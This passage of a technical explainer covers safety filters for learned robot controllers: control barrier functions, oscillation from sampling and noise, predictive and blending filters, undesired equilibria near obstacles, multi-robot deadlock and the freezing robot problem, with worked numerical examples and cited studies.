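Deep inside the safe set, *h* is large and is allowed to fall quickly, so most learned commands pass unchanged. At the edge, *h* is zero and is not allowed to fall at all. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) shows that when the command enters the equations of motion linearly and has no limits, the filter simply adds a correction in the direction that raises *h* fastest, just large enough to meet the condition.

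The constant α sets how early the filter acts. Take a robot simpler than the cart, whose controller commands its speed directly, and let *h* be its distance *d* to a wall. Since *h* falls at the robot's speed, the condition becomes

speed ≤ α*d*.

The table shows the result if the learned controller always commands 2 m/s toward the wall and the filter runs continuously.

| α (per second) | Distance at which the filter first acts | Hardest braking | Time from 4 m to 0.1 m |
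|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 m | 1 m/s² | 7.4 s |
| 1 | 2 m | 2 m/s² | 4.0 s |
| 4 | 0.5 m | 8 m/s² | 2.2 s |

With a small α, the filter brakes early and gently, and the robot approaches slowly. With a large α, it leaves the learned controller alone for longer and then brakes hard, much as a switching monitor does. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off, in which high values make the filter less restrictive but more short-sighted. The robot's brakes also limit α. If they can manage only 2 m/s², the robot can't follow the last row of the table, and α must be 1 or less.

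### How checking at intervals brings the oscillation back

A real filter calculates a command and holds it until the next check. Let *T* be the time between checks. If the learned controller keeps commanding more speed than the filter permits, the robot moves at α*d* for *T* seconds, so its next distance is

*d* − *T* × α*d* = (1 − α*T*) × *d*.

Every check multiplies the distance by 1 − α*T*. If α*T* is less than 1, the distance shrinks smoothly. If α*T* is more than 1, the factor is negative and the robot overshoots. The filter then commands the robot to reverse, and the command changes sign at every check. If α*T* is more than 2, each swing is larger than the last.

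Suppose the limit is a painted line that the robot can cross, instead of a wall. The robot starts 2 cm from the line, and a check runs every 0.1 s.

| α (per second) | α*T* | Distance from the line at successive checks | Commanded speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 cm | 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 m/s |
| 15 | 1.5 | 2, −1, 0.5, −0.25 cm | 0.30, −0.15, 0.08, −0.04 m/s |
| 25 | 2.5 | 2, −3, 4.5, −6.8 cm | 0.50, −0.75, 1.13, −1.69 m/s |

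In the last row, the swings grow until the learned controller's speed or the motors limit them. Here the oscillation also violates safety, because a negative distance means the robot has crossed the line. A delay makes the oscillation worse. If each command takes effect one check late, the robot overshoots once α*T* exceeds 0.25, and the swings grow once it exceeds 1.

Engineers can avoid the overshoot by writing the condition for discrete steps in the first place. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, use the standard version,

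next *h* ≥ (1 − γ) × present *h*,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. For the speed-controlled robot, γ is α*T*, so the rule permits no value that would carry the robot over the line. More complicated robots can leave the safe set between checks and return before the next one. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) deals with this by adding a safety margin at each check, which puts an upper limit on the permitted decay rate for a given interval.

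Another sampling problem arises when the command momentarily has no effect on *h*. Suppose the command sets the cart's acceleration, and *h* is the cart's distance to the wall minus its stopping distance, *d* − *v*²/4. When the cart is still, its acceleration doesn't immediately change *h*, so every command satisfies the condition. If the cart is 1.5 cm from the wall, the filter can pass full acceleration toward the wall. By the next check, the cart is 0.5 cm away and needs 1 cm to stop.

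*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (2024) describes a failure in which a briefly inactive filter lets through a command that it can't correct one step later. The paper tests three remedies in simulation and on a real quadrotor. A follow-up, *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024), links the same failure to both chattering and safety violations. It combines several barrier functions to keep the filter from becoming inactive, and derives a maximum time between checks.

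### Noise, and oscillation without sampling

Sensor noise affects filters much as it affects thresholds. Each small fluctuation may activate or deactivate the safety condition, which can cause the rapid toggling that Jäger and colleagues (2026) list among the weaknesses of filters.

Smoothing the noise can make a filter unsafe. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) tests a filter that receives an externally smoothed signal. The chattering stopped, but the smoothing had removed the command from the safety condition, so the filter could no longer steer the vehicle away from danger. None of the runs was safe, and on average the vehicle went 176 m past the boundary. The paper's own method builds the smoothing into the barrier function, so the filter can still steer the vehicle and the command varies less. However, with a 5 cm safety margin and one choice of smoothing, the resulting lag led to boundary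 violations in 8% of runs and increased the chattering.

A filter can make a stable robot oscillate even with perfect sensors and continuous checking. In *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) study a linear system with two state variables, a stable controller and one straight boundary, which is about the simplest case possible. They prove that the filtered system can oscillate or diverge without crossing the boundary. For controllers that already tend to overshoot, the value of α affects which starting points lead back to the target.

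Choi and colleagues identify a related danger in variables that the barrier function doesn't cover. A filter can keep *h* positive while one of these variables grows without limit, even though it would have stayed bounded without the filter. Making the smallest possible correction to a stable controller can therefore produce an unstable system, just as switching between two stable controllers can. Choi and colleagues recommend checking the stability of these variables along with the safety condition.

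### Smoothing a filter that acts at the last moment

For a complicated robot, it is hard to find a control barrier function that respects the limits of the motors. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes a suitable function numerically. For every state, it calculates how close the robot would come to an obstacle under optimal control and worst-case disturbances. The result, *V*, is positive where the robot can still avoid the obstacle and zero at the edge of the recoverable set.

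The usual way to apply *V* is the *least restrictive filter*, which passes every learned command while *V* is positive. When *V* reaches zero, the filter applies the command that increases *V* fastest. For most robots, this is the maximum command in one direction or the other, which engineers call *bang-bang* control. The filter therefore behaves like a switching monitor with the largest possible recoverable set, and intervenes as late as possible.

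In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) observe that many less drastic commands are also safe at the edge. They propose two smoother filters:

- The *smooth least restrictive filter* still waits until the edge, but then applies the command closest to the learned one that keeps *V* constant.
- The *smooth blending filter* acts at every step and limits how fast *V* may fall, using the same condition as a control barrier function filter, with *V* as *h*.

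If *V* is exact and smooth, the second filter can always find a safe command with any non-negative α, so its designers can adjust α while the robot is running. With a hand-designed barrier function, the wrong α can leave the filter with no permitted command.

Borquez and colleagues simulated a blimp flying among spherical obstacles. The blimp slightly clipped the obstacles under both filters that waited until the edge to intervene, because the computation used a finite grid and time step. It never touched them under the blending filter. With α = 4, it passed fairly close to the obstacles, while with α = 0.75 it took a winding, inefficient route.

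They then tested the filters on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that drove at 0.3 m/s through a cluttered area. To avoid the clipping, the two last-moment filters triggered slightly before the edge, when *V* reached 0.05. The least restrictive filter turned the robot as sharply as it could. The smooth version used less control effort and produced less jerk, but needed more computation. With α = 0.5, the blending filter stayed farthest from the obstacles but used more effort and produced more jerk than with α = 2. A smaller α therefore doesn't always make the motion smoother, because the filter may have to keep turning the robot away from obstacles that the learned controller keeps steering it toward. Borquez and colleagues recommend the blending filter with a high α.

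They also describe a case where a filter based on the slope of *V* fails. When a robot heads straight for an obstacle, hard left and hard right turns may be equally good. *V* has a kink at that point, so it has no single slope for the filter to use. The filter can instead use the slope on one side, or a smoothed version of *V* that gives up a little of the recoverable set.

More recent work extends this kind of tuning to simpler, faster filters. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) turns a precomputed safe set, which filters would normally enforce only at its edge, directly into a barrier function. On an electric motor drive, the filter took at most 28 microseconds per command, well within the 150 available.

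### Minimising future corrections as well as the present one

All these filters minimise the correction at the current step and ignore later ones. Letting the learned controller continue for one more step may require no correction now but a violent one later. Suppose a robot has to lose 0.4 m/s. A filter that does this in one 0.1 s interval needs a correction of 4 m/s², whose square is 16. Four corrections of 1 m/s², each lasting one interval, remove the same speed, and their squares add up to only 4.

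Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues built this foresight into a *predictive safety filter*, which plans a short sequence of commands at every step. The sequence has to keep the robot within its limits despite bounded model errors, and end in a region where a simple controller can keep it safe. The filter applies the first command and then plans again. The standard version makes only that first command as close as possible to the learned one. The multi-step version minimises

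Σ *w*ⱼ ‖*c*ⱼ‖², summed over the next *M* steps,

where *c*ⱼ is the difference between the planned command at step *j* and the command the learned controller would give then. The weights *w*ⱼ shrink by 15% per step, so later corrections count less. The limits on the robot's motion are the same in both versions, so the multi-step filter keeps the original safety guarantee.

The filter predicts the learned controller's future commands by simulating it on a model of the robot. This works for a neural network, but a filter can't query a human operator in the same way.

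In the 2023 experiment, a palm-sized Crazyflie drone was commanded to fly back and forth along a 3 m line once every 10 s. The filter had to keep it within 0.75 m of the centre and below 0.5 m/s. A conventional controller that ignored both limits stood in for the learned one. It set target positions for the drone's internal controller to follow. Each filter was tested on five flights, planned ten steps ahead and made 497 decisions per flight.

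| Filter | Rate of change of the command (m/s) | Size of corrections (m) | Largest correction (m) | Number of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – | – |
| One step | 30.26 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One step, with a penalty on command changes | 15.86 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |
| *M* = 2 | 23.21 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| *M* = 5 | 13.69 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| *M* = 10 | 6.18 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |

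With *M* = 10, the swing near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. The size of the corrections and the largest correction both fell by about a third. But the filter corrected 39% of the commands instead of 15%, because it started earlier and spread its corrections over more steps. Less chattering can therefore mean more frequent overriding, and a team that aims for fewer overrides may make the robot's motion rougher.

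The multi-step filter didn't remove the chattering completely, since the command still changed more than twice as fast as without a filter. In simulation, each planning problem also took about 7% longer to solve with *M* = 2, 22% longer with *M* = 5 and 60% longer with *M* = 10. Those simulations included two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and the filter reduced the command's rate of change by up to 73%.

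A more obvious remedy, shown in the third row of the table, is to penalise changes in the command directly. This halved the rate of change but led to corrections at 60% of the steps. The penalty applies everywhere, so it also alters rapid commands that are safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated cart following a fast but safe back-and-forth path. The one-step and multi-step filters did not intervene, while the filter with the penalty pulled the cart well off the path. The penalty may suit a robot whose motors can't tolerate rapid changes, but it removes some of the agility for which engineers use a learned controller.

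### What newer predictive filters add

The multi-step filter compares commands, not positions, so a robot that has swerved around an obstacle may continue on a parallel path instead of returning to its original one. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (Roullier, Chevet and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a 23-tonne construction machine that bends in the middle. Its filter simulates the learned controller to obtain an intended path, then penalises any departure from that path by the front or rear half of the machine. In simulation, the filter avoided every obstacle and stayed closer to the path than existing filters.

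The filter also ran in real time on the actual loader under production conditions. This was possible because a separate learned controller adjusts the engine and brakes 100 times a second, which makes the machine respond predictably to speed commands. The filter therefore needs only a simple model for its predictions, and it plans four times a second. A safety margin covers the model's errors, so the filter is still somewhat conservative.

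Autenrieb and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the total correction still to come from any state, measured as a sum of squares, so their filter doesn't have to plan a sequence during the run. For each possible command, the filter adds the correction it would make now to the network's estimate for the next state. It penalises a command if this total exceeds the estimate for the current state by more than a set tolerance. The filter may therefore correct a command that is safe now but would lead to larger corrections later. The filter must still satisfy the barrier condition, so a poor estimate can waste effort but can't make it pass an unsafe command.

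On a simulated quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles, this approach roughly halved the average total correction over 100 new starting points, compared with a standard control barrier function filter. Three separately trained networks gave consistent results, and the filter needed less computation than the predictive filter in the same test. However, the network learns the future corrections for one controller among fixed obstacles, so developers will probably have to retrain it if they retrain the controller or move the obstacles.

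Two other designs also account for corrections over time. *Layered Safety* (2026) plans velocity commands on a simplified model of a robot and minimises their total departure from the original commands. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter over whole runs, without a model. In tests on a simple moving mass, the filter began correcting early near danger and left safe commands almost unchanged. It had no violations, even with noise so strong that a conventional predictive filter couldn't find a safe plan.

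### Does a blend inherit either controller's guarantee?

Blending also avoids sudden jumps, but a weighted average of two commands may be unsafe even if both are safe. For example, when Borquez and colleagues' robot drives straight at an obstacle, turning hard left or hard right avoids it, but the average of those two commands keeps the robot driving straight at it.

For a control barrier function with linear conditions, the average of two permitted commands is always permitted. If the learned command breaks the condition, however, a blend of the learned and backup commands is safe only if the backup's weight is large enough. Suppose the speed-controlled robot may go no faster than 0.5 m/s, the learned controller commands 2 m/s and the backup commands a stop. The backup's weight must then be at least 75%. At exactly 75%, the blend gives 0.5 m/s, the speed a filter would choose. In this case,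 a correcting filter is a blend that recalculates its weight from the safety condition at every check. A blend that sets its weights by any other rule needs its own proof of safety.

Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, blended two controllers' commands without such a proof. Their one-tenth-scale car used a weighted average of the steering commands from a neural network and a conventional lane-following program. They used reinforcement learning to set the weights and the speed, rewarding the car for driving fast and staying near the centre of the track. The network received about 95% of the weight on straight sections and 80% on curves.

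The lane follower would have made a poor backup by itself. It was reliable only up to about 0.35 m/s, and at 0.65 m/s it left the track in curves 10 times in ten laps, compared with 8 times for the network. The blend left the track only 3 times at that speed. When the learning algorithm controlled the speed, the blend averaged about 0.4 m/s. So a blend can perform better than either of its parts, probably because they make different mistakes, but the team recommends the method only where occasional violations are acceptable.

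Kaynama and colleagues' blend avoids this weakness by giving the safety command full weight at the edge of the safe region. Fisher and colleagues use a similar idea for a robot whose physical properties, such as mass, are uncertain. Their filter calculates two corrections, one based on the assumption that the controller has already adapted to the robot and one that covers the worst case. It applies the first far from the boundary and the second near it, shifting gradually from one to the other in between. Because the worst-case correction is fully in force before the robot reaches the boundary, Fisher and colleagues can prove that the robot stays safe.

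The filter still chattered in simulation. The test robot was a mass on a spring, and its target was inside a pillar it had to avoid. The filter updated its command 100 times a second, and when the window was narrow, the robot could cross it between updates. The correction then jumped from one extreme to the other and pushed the robot back across. A narrow window acts much like a large α, since a small movement changes the command a lot.

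The chattering disappeared when Fisher and colleagues shortened the time step. The cart's switching monitor, by contrast, chattered faster when it checked more often. This is because a blend can settle on an intermediate command if it checks often enough, but a switching monitor has no intermediate commands, however often it checks.

A real computer can't shorten its time step indefinitely, so the window also widened quickly when the robot strayed from its predicted motion and narrowed slowly afterwards. This worked somewhat like a hysteresis band, but it needed tuning by hand and some chattering remained. The chattering finally stopped when the filter used measurements during the run to narrow the possible ranges of the spring's stiffness, the damping and the mass, which brought the two corrections closer together.

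## Why does a safe robot get stuck?

A safety filter can smooth a robot's motion and still leave it stopped a few metres from its goal, because staying still is usually safe. The backup controller may stop the robot while the learned controller keeps issuing the same forbidden command. The filter's correction may exactly cancel the learned command, so the robot doesn't move. Several robots may block one another, or a robot may be unable to rule out a collision with nearby people in any direction.

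### The backup stops, and the learned controller repeats itself

After the backup stops the cart, the cart can stay stopped because its learned controller keeps proposing the same rejected command. A neural network without memory or randomness always gives the same output for the same input, and its input stays the same while the cart stands still unless the designers feed the override back to the network.

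Randomness in the learned controller may not help much. If the controller samples its commands and one in a thousand is acceptable, a monitor that checks ten times a second will accept one every 100 s on average. Reversing at 2 m/s² for one 0.1 s interval moves the cart only 1 cm, and the monitor will probably reject the next command.

The trigger rule can also keep a robot stuck. The rule based on *T*(*v*) does not check the proposed command, so a cart at rest with no margin left stays under the backup even if the learned controller's command is to reverse. A hysteresis band that is too wide has the same effect farther from the wall. A monitor that checks the proposed command, such as the one by Mehmood and colleagues, would let the cart back away.

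### How a filter creates a stopping point

A correcting filter can reduce a command to zero, even though it has no separate backup that stops the robot. For example, suppose a robot controls its velocity directly, its goal is at the origin, and a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1 m is centred at (2, 0). The learned command always points at the goal, with a speed in m/s equal to the remaining distance in metres.

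At the edge of the disc, the filter removes the part of the learned command that points into the disc and leaves the part that runs along the surface. At most points on the far side from the goal, the remaining part carries the robot around the disc. At (3, 0), however, the learned command is 3 m/s straight into the disc, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops at an *undesired equilibrium*. The robot does not get stuck at (1, 0), which lies on the same line, because the command there points away from the disc.

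A filter of this kind can create such points only on the boundary of the safe set. Inside the set, the filter lets the barrier function *h* fall, up to a limited rate. A motionless robot keeps *h* constant, which is strictly within that limit, so the filter passes the learned command unchanged. If the robot is at rest inside the set, the learned command must therefore be zero.

Some controllers combine the barrier condition with a second, softer condition that rewards progress toward the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) shows that these controllers can also stop a robot in open space. The paper proposes a modified version that removes the interior stopping points but only one type of stopping point on the boundary.

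### Will the robot slide off or stay?

Whether the robot remains at (3, 0) depends on what follows a small sideways push. Suppose the push moves it a short distance *s* along the surface of an obstacle. Let *D* be its distance to the goal and *R* the surface's radius of curvature, which for a disc is the disc's radius. Two directions then turn back toward the line on which the robot stood:

- The direction straight into the obstacle turns by an angle of *s*/*R*.
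- The direction to the goal turns by an angle of *s*/*D*.

The part of the command that survives the filter depends on the difference between these angles. If the learned command has speed *c*, the robot slides away from the equilibrium at about

*c* × (1/*R* − 1/*D*) × *s*.

If *D* is larger than *R*, this speed is positive, so the offset grows and the robot escapes. If *D* is smaller, the robot slides back and stays stuck. The table shows the results of this test for four obstacles that each stop the robot 3 m from its goal.

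| Surface where the robot stops | *R* | Small sideways offset after 1 s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 m | 7.4 times as large | Escapes |
| Gently bulging barrier | 5 m | 0.67 times as large | Trapped |
| Flat wall | Infinite | 0.37 times as large | Trapped |
| Hollow that curves round the robot | 5 m, curving the other way | 0.20 times as large | Trapped |

A disc that blocks the way always passes the test, because the goal lies beyond its far side, which makes *D* more than 2*R*. A flat wall never passes, so if a 4 m board stands squarely between the robot and its goal, the robot slides to the middle of the board and stops, 2 m from either end.

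In theory, only a robot that approaches the disc exactly along the centre line gets stuck. With an offset of just 1 mm at the surface, it moves round and off the disc in about 4 s. A real robot may also get stuck slightly off the line, because the filtered command at an offset of 1 mm is only 2 mm/s and its motors may not respond to so small a command. If the wheels don't turn for commands below 1 cm/s, the robot will stay put at any offset of less than 5 mm.

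### When a disc becomes a trap

The test assumes that the learned command points straight at the goal, but many controllers give commands that don't. *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability from the Choice of Control Barrier Function* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) uses the same disc and goal with a controller that corrects sideways errors five times as strongly as errors along the line to the goal. At (3, 0) the filter again cancels the command. If the robot moves sideways by *s*, the controller now commands 5*s* back toward the line, along with 3 m/s forward, so the command points at a spot on the line only 3/5 = 0.6 m ahead. This distance replaces *D* in the test, and the robot is trapped because it is less than the disc's radius.

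Chen and colleagues found two more equilibria, at (2.5, 0.87) and (2.5, −0.87). These are *saddle points*, which attract the robot from some directions and repel it in others. On the surface of the disc, a robot between them slides to (3, 0) and gets stuck, while a robot beyond them slides round to the goal.

*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) had already shown that one rounded obstacle can be enough to trap a robot. The controller was of the combined type, with the barrier as a hard condition and progress toward the goal as a soft one. The goal function weighted horizontal errors six times as heavily as vertical ones, and the obstacle was a disc of radius 1.5 centred 3 units above the goal. The robot came to rest on top of the disc, 4.5 units from the goal. By the same reasoning as before,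 the command there points at a spot 4.5/6 = 0.75 units away, which is half the disc's radius. Even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, got stuck there, though it would have slid off if the weights had been equal.

A filter of this kind always leaves at least one undesired equilibrium around an isolated obstacle. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that, for a system with two state variables and one bounded obstacle, saddle points outnumber traps by exactly one, leaving aside borderline cases. The disc has one saddle and no trap with the direct controller, and two saddles and one trap with the lopsided controller. There is always at least one saddle because the robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, and somewhere in between a continuous command must send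 it neither way.

At best, therefore, a designer can hope for a single saddle, which a robot will rarely hit. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a simulation that achieved this. The initial controller had a trap on the edge of a disc, but after training, every simulated path led to the goal.

Retraining the controller can't always remove the traps. Mestres and colleagues describe a non-convex obstacle that has a trap whichever stabilising controller the designer chooses. In another of their examples, every stabilising linear controller produces a flat stretch of boundary, one unit long, made up entirely of undesired equilibria. Inside a closed arena, however, there are as many saddles as traps, so there may be none of either.

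### Why retuning the filter doesn't remove the trap

Chen and colleagues proved that adjusting the constant α, which determines how early a filter acts, does not change where the robot can get stuck. On the boundary, *h* is zero, so α*h* is zero for any α. Designers can describe the same safe set with many barrier functions, but at the boundary all of them increase in the same direction, straight out of the obstacle. The filter therefore removes the same part of the command whichever α or barrier function the designer chooses, and the equilibria do not move.

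Changing α also doesn't affect whether an equilibrium attracts or repels, and neither does replacing the barrier function with a smooth rescaling of it. These changes do affect the size of the trapped region, but they follow no simple rule that designers could use. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, making α ten times larger enlarged the region from which the robot reached its goal with one barrier function, but shrank it with another for the same disc.

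A wider safety margin doesn't remove the equilibrium, because the equilibrium moves outward with the boundary. It can also make escape slower. Adding 0.5 m to the radius of the disc in the first example reduces the growth rate of a small offset from 2 to 1.3 per second. Reis and Aguiar (2024) argue in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* that designers may still feel they have to use very conservative margins, because a trapped robot can sit right beside the unsafe region, where a small error could lead to a failure. A margin widened because of one deadlock can then cause more needless overrides everywhere else.

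### Several obstacles

Two obstacles can trap a robot that could escape from either one alone. Suppose two discs of radius 1 m, centred at (2, 0.8) and (2, −0.8), replace the single disc. They overlap, and their edges meet in a notch at (2.6, 0). The upper disc stops a robot in the notch from moving forward and up, and the lower disc stops it from moving forward and down. The filter cancels its command, as before. But a push to either side now moves the robot along the edge of one of the discs, and the learned command drives it back into the notch. Any robot that reaches the front of the pair less than 1.17 m from the centre line slides into the notch and stays there.

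*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) gives the general condition for an equilibrium with any number of obstacles, including overlapping ones. For an ordinary filter on a velocity-controlled robot, an equilibrium occurs where obstacle boundaries meet if the learned command is a sum of pushes straight into those obstacles. In the notch, that command is an equal push into each disc. The analysis covers both ordinary filters and the combined type, and includes a test of whether the robot can leave such a point.

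Cluttered rooms contain many notches, between chair legs or where a cabinet meets a wall. We can therefore infer little about whether a robot will get stuck indoors from the reassuring result for a single disc.

### Moving without arriving

A robot can also fail to make progress while it keeps moving. Mestres and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred 2 units from the goal. The controller pulls the system toward the goal's axis six times as strongly as along it, and also rotates it about that axis. From the right starting point, the filtered system circles on the back of the ball forever. This path, called a *limit cycle*, exists for every choice of barrier function and α.

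This particular circle poses little danger because nearby trajectories move away from it. A system slightly outside it goes around the ball to the goal, while one slightly inside spirals in to the point farthest from the goal and stops there, so the practical risk is again an ordinary trap. For systems with two state variables and a finite number of obstacles, Mestres and colleagues proved that a large enough α rules out limit cycles.

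Some safety rules make a robot move away from its goal indefinitely. Suppose a robot controls its acceleration, and a badly chosen rule requires its outward speed in m/s to be at least one less than its distance from the goal in metres. At the goal, the robot can stand still without breaking the rule. At 2 m, it must move outward at 1 m/s or more, and the required speed rises as it gets farther away. No controller that obeys the rule can bring it back, so the problem is the rule, not the filter.

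Mestres and colleagues show that a flat boundary with this effect exists for every linear system that has fewer commands than state variables. If the obstacle is bounded, a large enough α prevents the problem for any chosen region of starting points. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems and Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives conditions under which flat boundaries cause undesired equilibria or make the system move away forever, and others under which the system always reaches its goal.

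### Robots that block each other

Two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each one's goal is behind the other. Each runs its own filter, which stops it from coming closer than 1 m to the other robot. They slow down and stop 1 m apart. Both filters are working correctly, but neither robot moves aside, because its controller keeps commanding motion toward the goal and its filter allows zero speed in that direction.

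Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) reported in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* that robots with conflicting goals sometimes deadlocked under the safety filters. The filters still ruled out collisions, but the robots could not finish their tasks, and the team left the problem for future work. They also noted that in crowded situations the filters' conditions can contradict one another, leaving no permitted command.

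In *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) define a robot as deadlocked when its filter outputs zero in response to a nonzero command. They proved that two robots always deadlock if they start on the line through their goals and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot. Giving one robot a stronger pull toward its goal changes where they meet but doesn't prevent the deadlock. Near the minimum distance, the filters limit both robots to the same approach speed, and this limit falls to zero as the gap closes.

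The curvature test shows why this deadlock breaks easily. Relative to one robot, the other is at the centre of a disc with a radius of 1 m, and the first robot's target position, measured relative to the other robot, is on the far side. If the two robots are identical, *D* is larger than *R*, so any sideways offset grows and they slide past each other. Grover and colleagues agree that small disturbances can free deadlocked robots, but warn that the deadlock may recur.

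Larger groups can get stuck more firmly. When Grover and colleagues ran three Kheperas, which are small wheeled laboratory robots, the robots deadlocked and stayed that way until a person intervened. The small errors in movement and position measurement that all laboratory robots have were evidently not enough to free them.

*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019), an earlier paper by the same team, compares deadlock to a balance of forces. The learned command pulls each robot toward its goal, the filter pushes it away from every neighbour at the minimum distance, and the robot stops when these cancel. A robot wedged between two neighbours is stuck in the same way as one in the notch between two discs. As the number of robots increases, the number of possible arrangements rises steeply and the analysis becomes roughly exponentially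 harder.

Listing every deadlock in advance is impractical for a large team. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) instead proposes an indicator that lets robots check, as they move, whether they need to resolve a deadlock.

### The freezing robot problem

People are harder to plan around than discs because a robot has to predict where they will go. When these predictions become too uncertain, every path forward appears to risk a collision, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a person would walk through the same crowd easily. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

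Suppose a robot and a person approach each other along a corridor on parallel lines 2 m apart. The robot has to keep 0.8 m away, so it can tolerate an error of 1.2 m in the person's predicted sideways position. If people may drift sideways at up to 0.4 m/s, the possible error reaches 1.2 m after 3 s. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, anyone more than 6 m away could therefore be in the robot's path by the time they meet. A planner that requires a clear path for the next 5 s won't let the robot set off.

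With only one person nearby, the problem is temporary. As the person approaches, the prediction covers a shorter time, so the uncertainty shrinks and a path opens. In a busy corridor, another person is 6 m away by then, so the robot may wait as long as people keep coming.

A monitor that only checks whether the robot can stop in time uses a shorter prediction horizon, so the robot is less likely to freeze, but it still needs space. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and takes half a second and 0.25 m to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 m/s could come 0.75 m closer. Adding the required distance of 0.8 m, the robot needs 1.8 m of free floor in front of it, and a dense crowd rarely leaves that much.

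Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of where people will walk are not enough to keep a robot from getting stuck. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk in its absence, a dense crowd might contain no gap wide enough for it. People get through such crowds because others make room for them. A robot that assumes pedestrians never react to it ignores this cooperation and finds no path. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly.

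A robot that counts on people to step aside is safe only if they do, so it gives up the guarantee of safety against the worst that people could do. But standing still also carries risk, because someone can walk into a stationary robot and a stalled robotaxi can block a road.

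## How can a stuck robot be got moving without giving up safety?

This problem has no complete solution for a robot that uses a fixed, smooth rule to compute its command from its position. If there is an obstacle on the floor, no such rule brings the robot to its goal from every starting point.

### The limit on smooth control laws

*Stability and stabilization* illustrates the limit with a dog, a stationary cat, and an obstacle between them. Somewhere the dog's choice has to switch abruptly from passing the obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, which a smooth rule can't do. The general argument uses a theorem of John Milnor. The starting points from which a smooth rule settles at the goal must form a region that could be stretched into open, unobstructed space, and a floor with an obstacle in it can't be stretched that way.

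Tan and Dimarogonas's improved filter still leaves a stopping point behind a disc-shaped obstacle. To explain why, they cite the standard robotics reference on this problem, *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary* (Koditschek and Rimon, 1990). The best a designer can hope for is that this point repels the robot.

Koditschek and Rimon showed how to achieve that with *navigation functions*. A navigation function works like a landscape in which the robot always moves downhill, with the goal at the lowest point and the walls and obstacles as equally high ridges. *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (2026) restates the key property that every other level spot is a saddle, so the robot reaches the goal from almost any start. Koditschek and Rimon built these functions for spaces with round obstacles and for any smooth deformation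 of such a space. The method needs a full map because, according to *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions*, the function encodes "complete information about the freespace and goal".

A robot can escape the limit by making abrupt decisions, by remembering which way it chose, or by adding randomness. An abrupt rule such as "go left if you are left of the centre line" can chatter when the position measurement is noisy, so it usually needs memory or a hysteresis band as well.

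Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, proves that random noise can get a stuck robot to its goal. The robot moves toward the goal with added noise whose strength grows with the square of the remaining distance. Far from the goal, the noise eventually moves the robot away from any point where it would otherwise stop. Near the goal, the noise fades, so the robot settles there. The robot reaches the goal with probability 1, provided that the boundary reflects it. On a real robot, the safety filter would have to provide this reflection.

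Noise can take a long time to free a stuck robot. Suppose the 4 m board from the previous section traps the robot, and sideways noise alone would typically shift it by 1 m in the first second. The robot needs about 27 s on average to get past one end of the board. If the noise is half as strong, it needs about 24 days. Elamvazhuthi likewise warns that with a non-convex obstacle the system may linger in the wrong place.

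### Planning a recovery that also helps the task

A backup that only stops the robot often causes the deadlock in the first place, so one remedy is to give the monitor something better to do than stop. The leading example builds on *model predictive shielding*, which Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced as a way to check safety during the run. At every step, the monitor does the following:

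1. It simulates the learned command for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup for up to *N* steps.
3. It passes the learned command if the simulated robot reaches a state where it can safely stay, without entering an unsafe state on the way. Otherwise it applies the backup's command.

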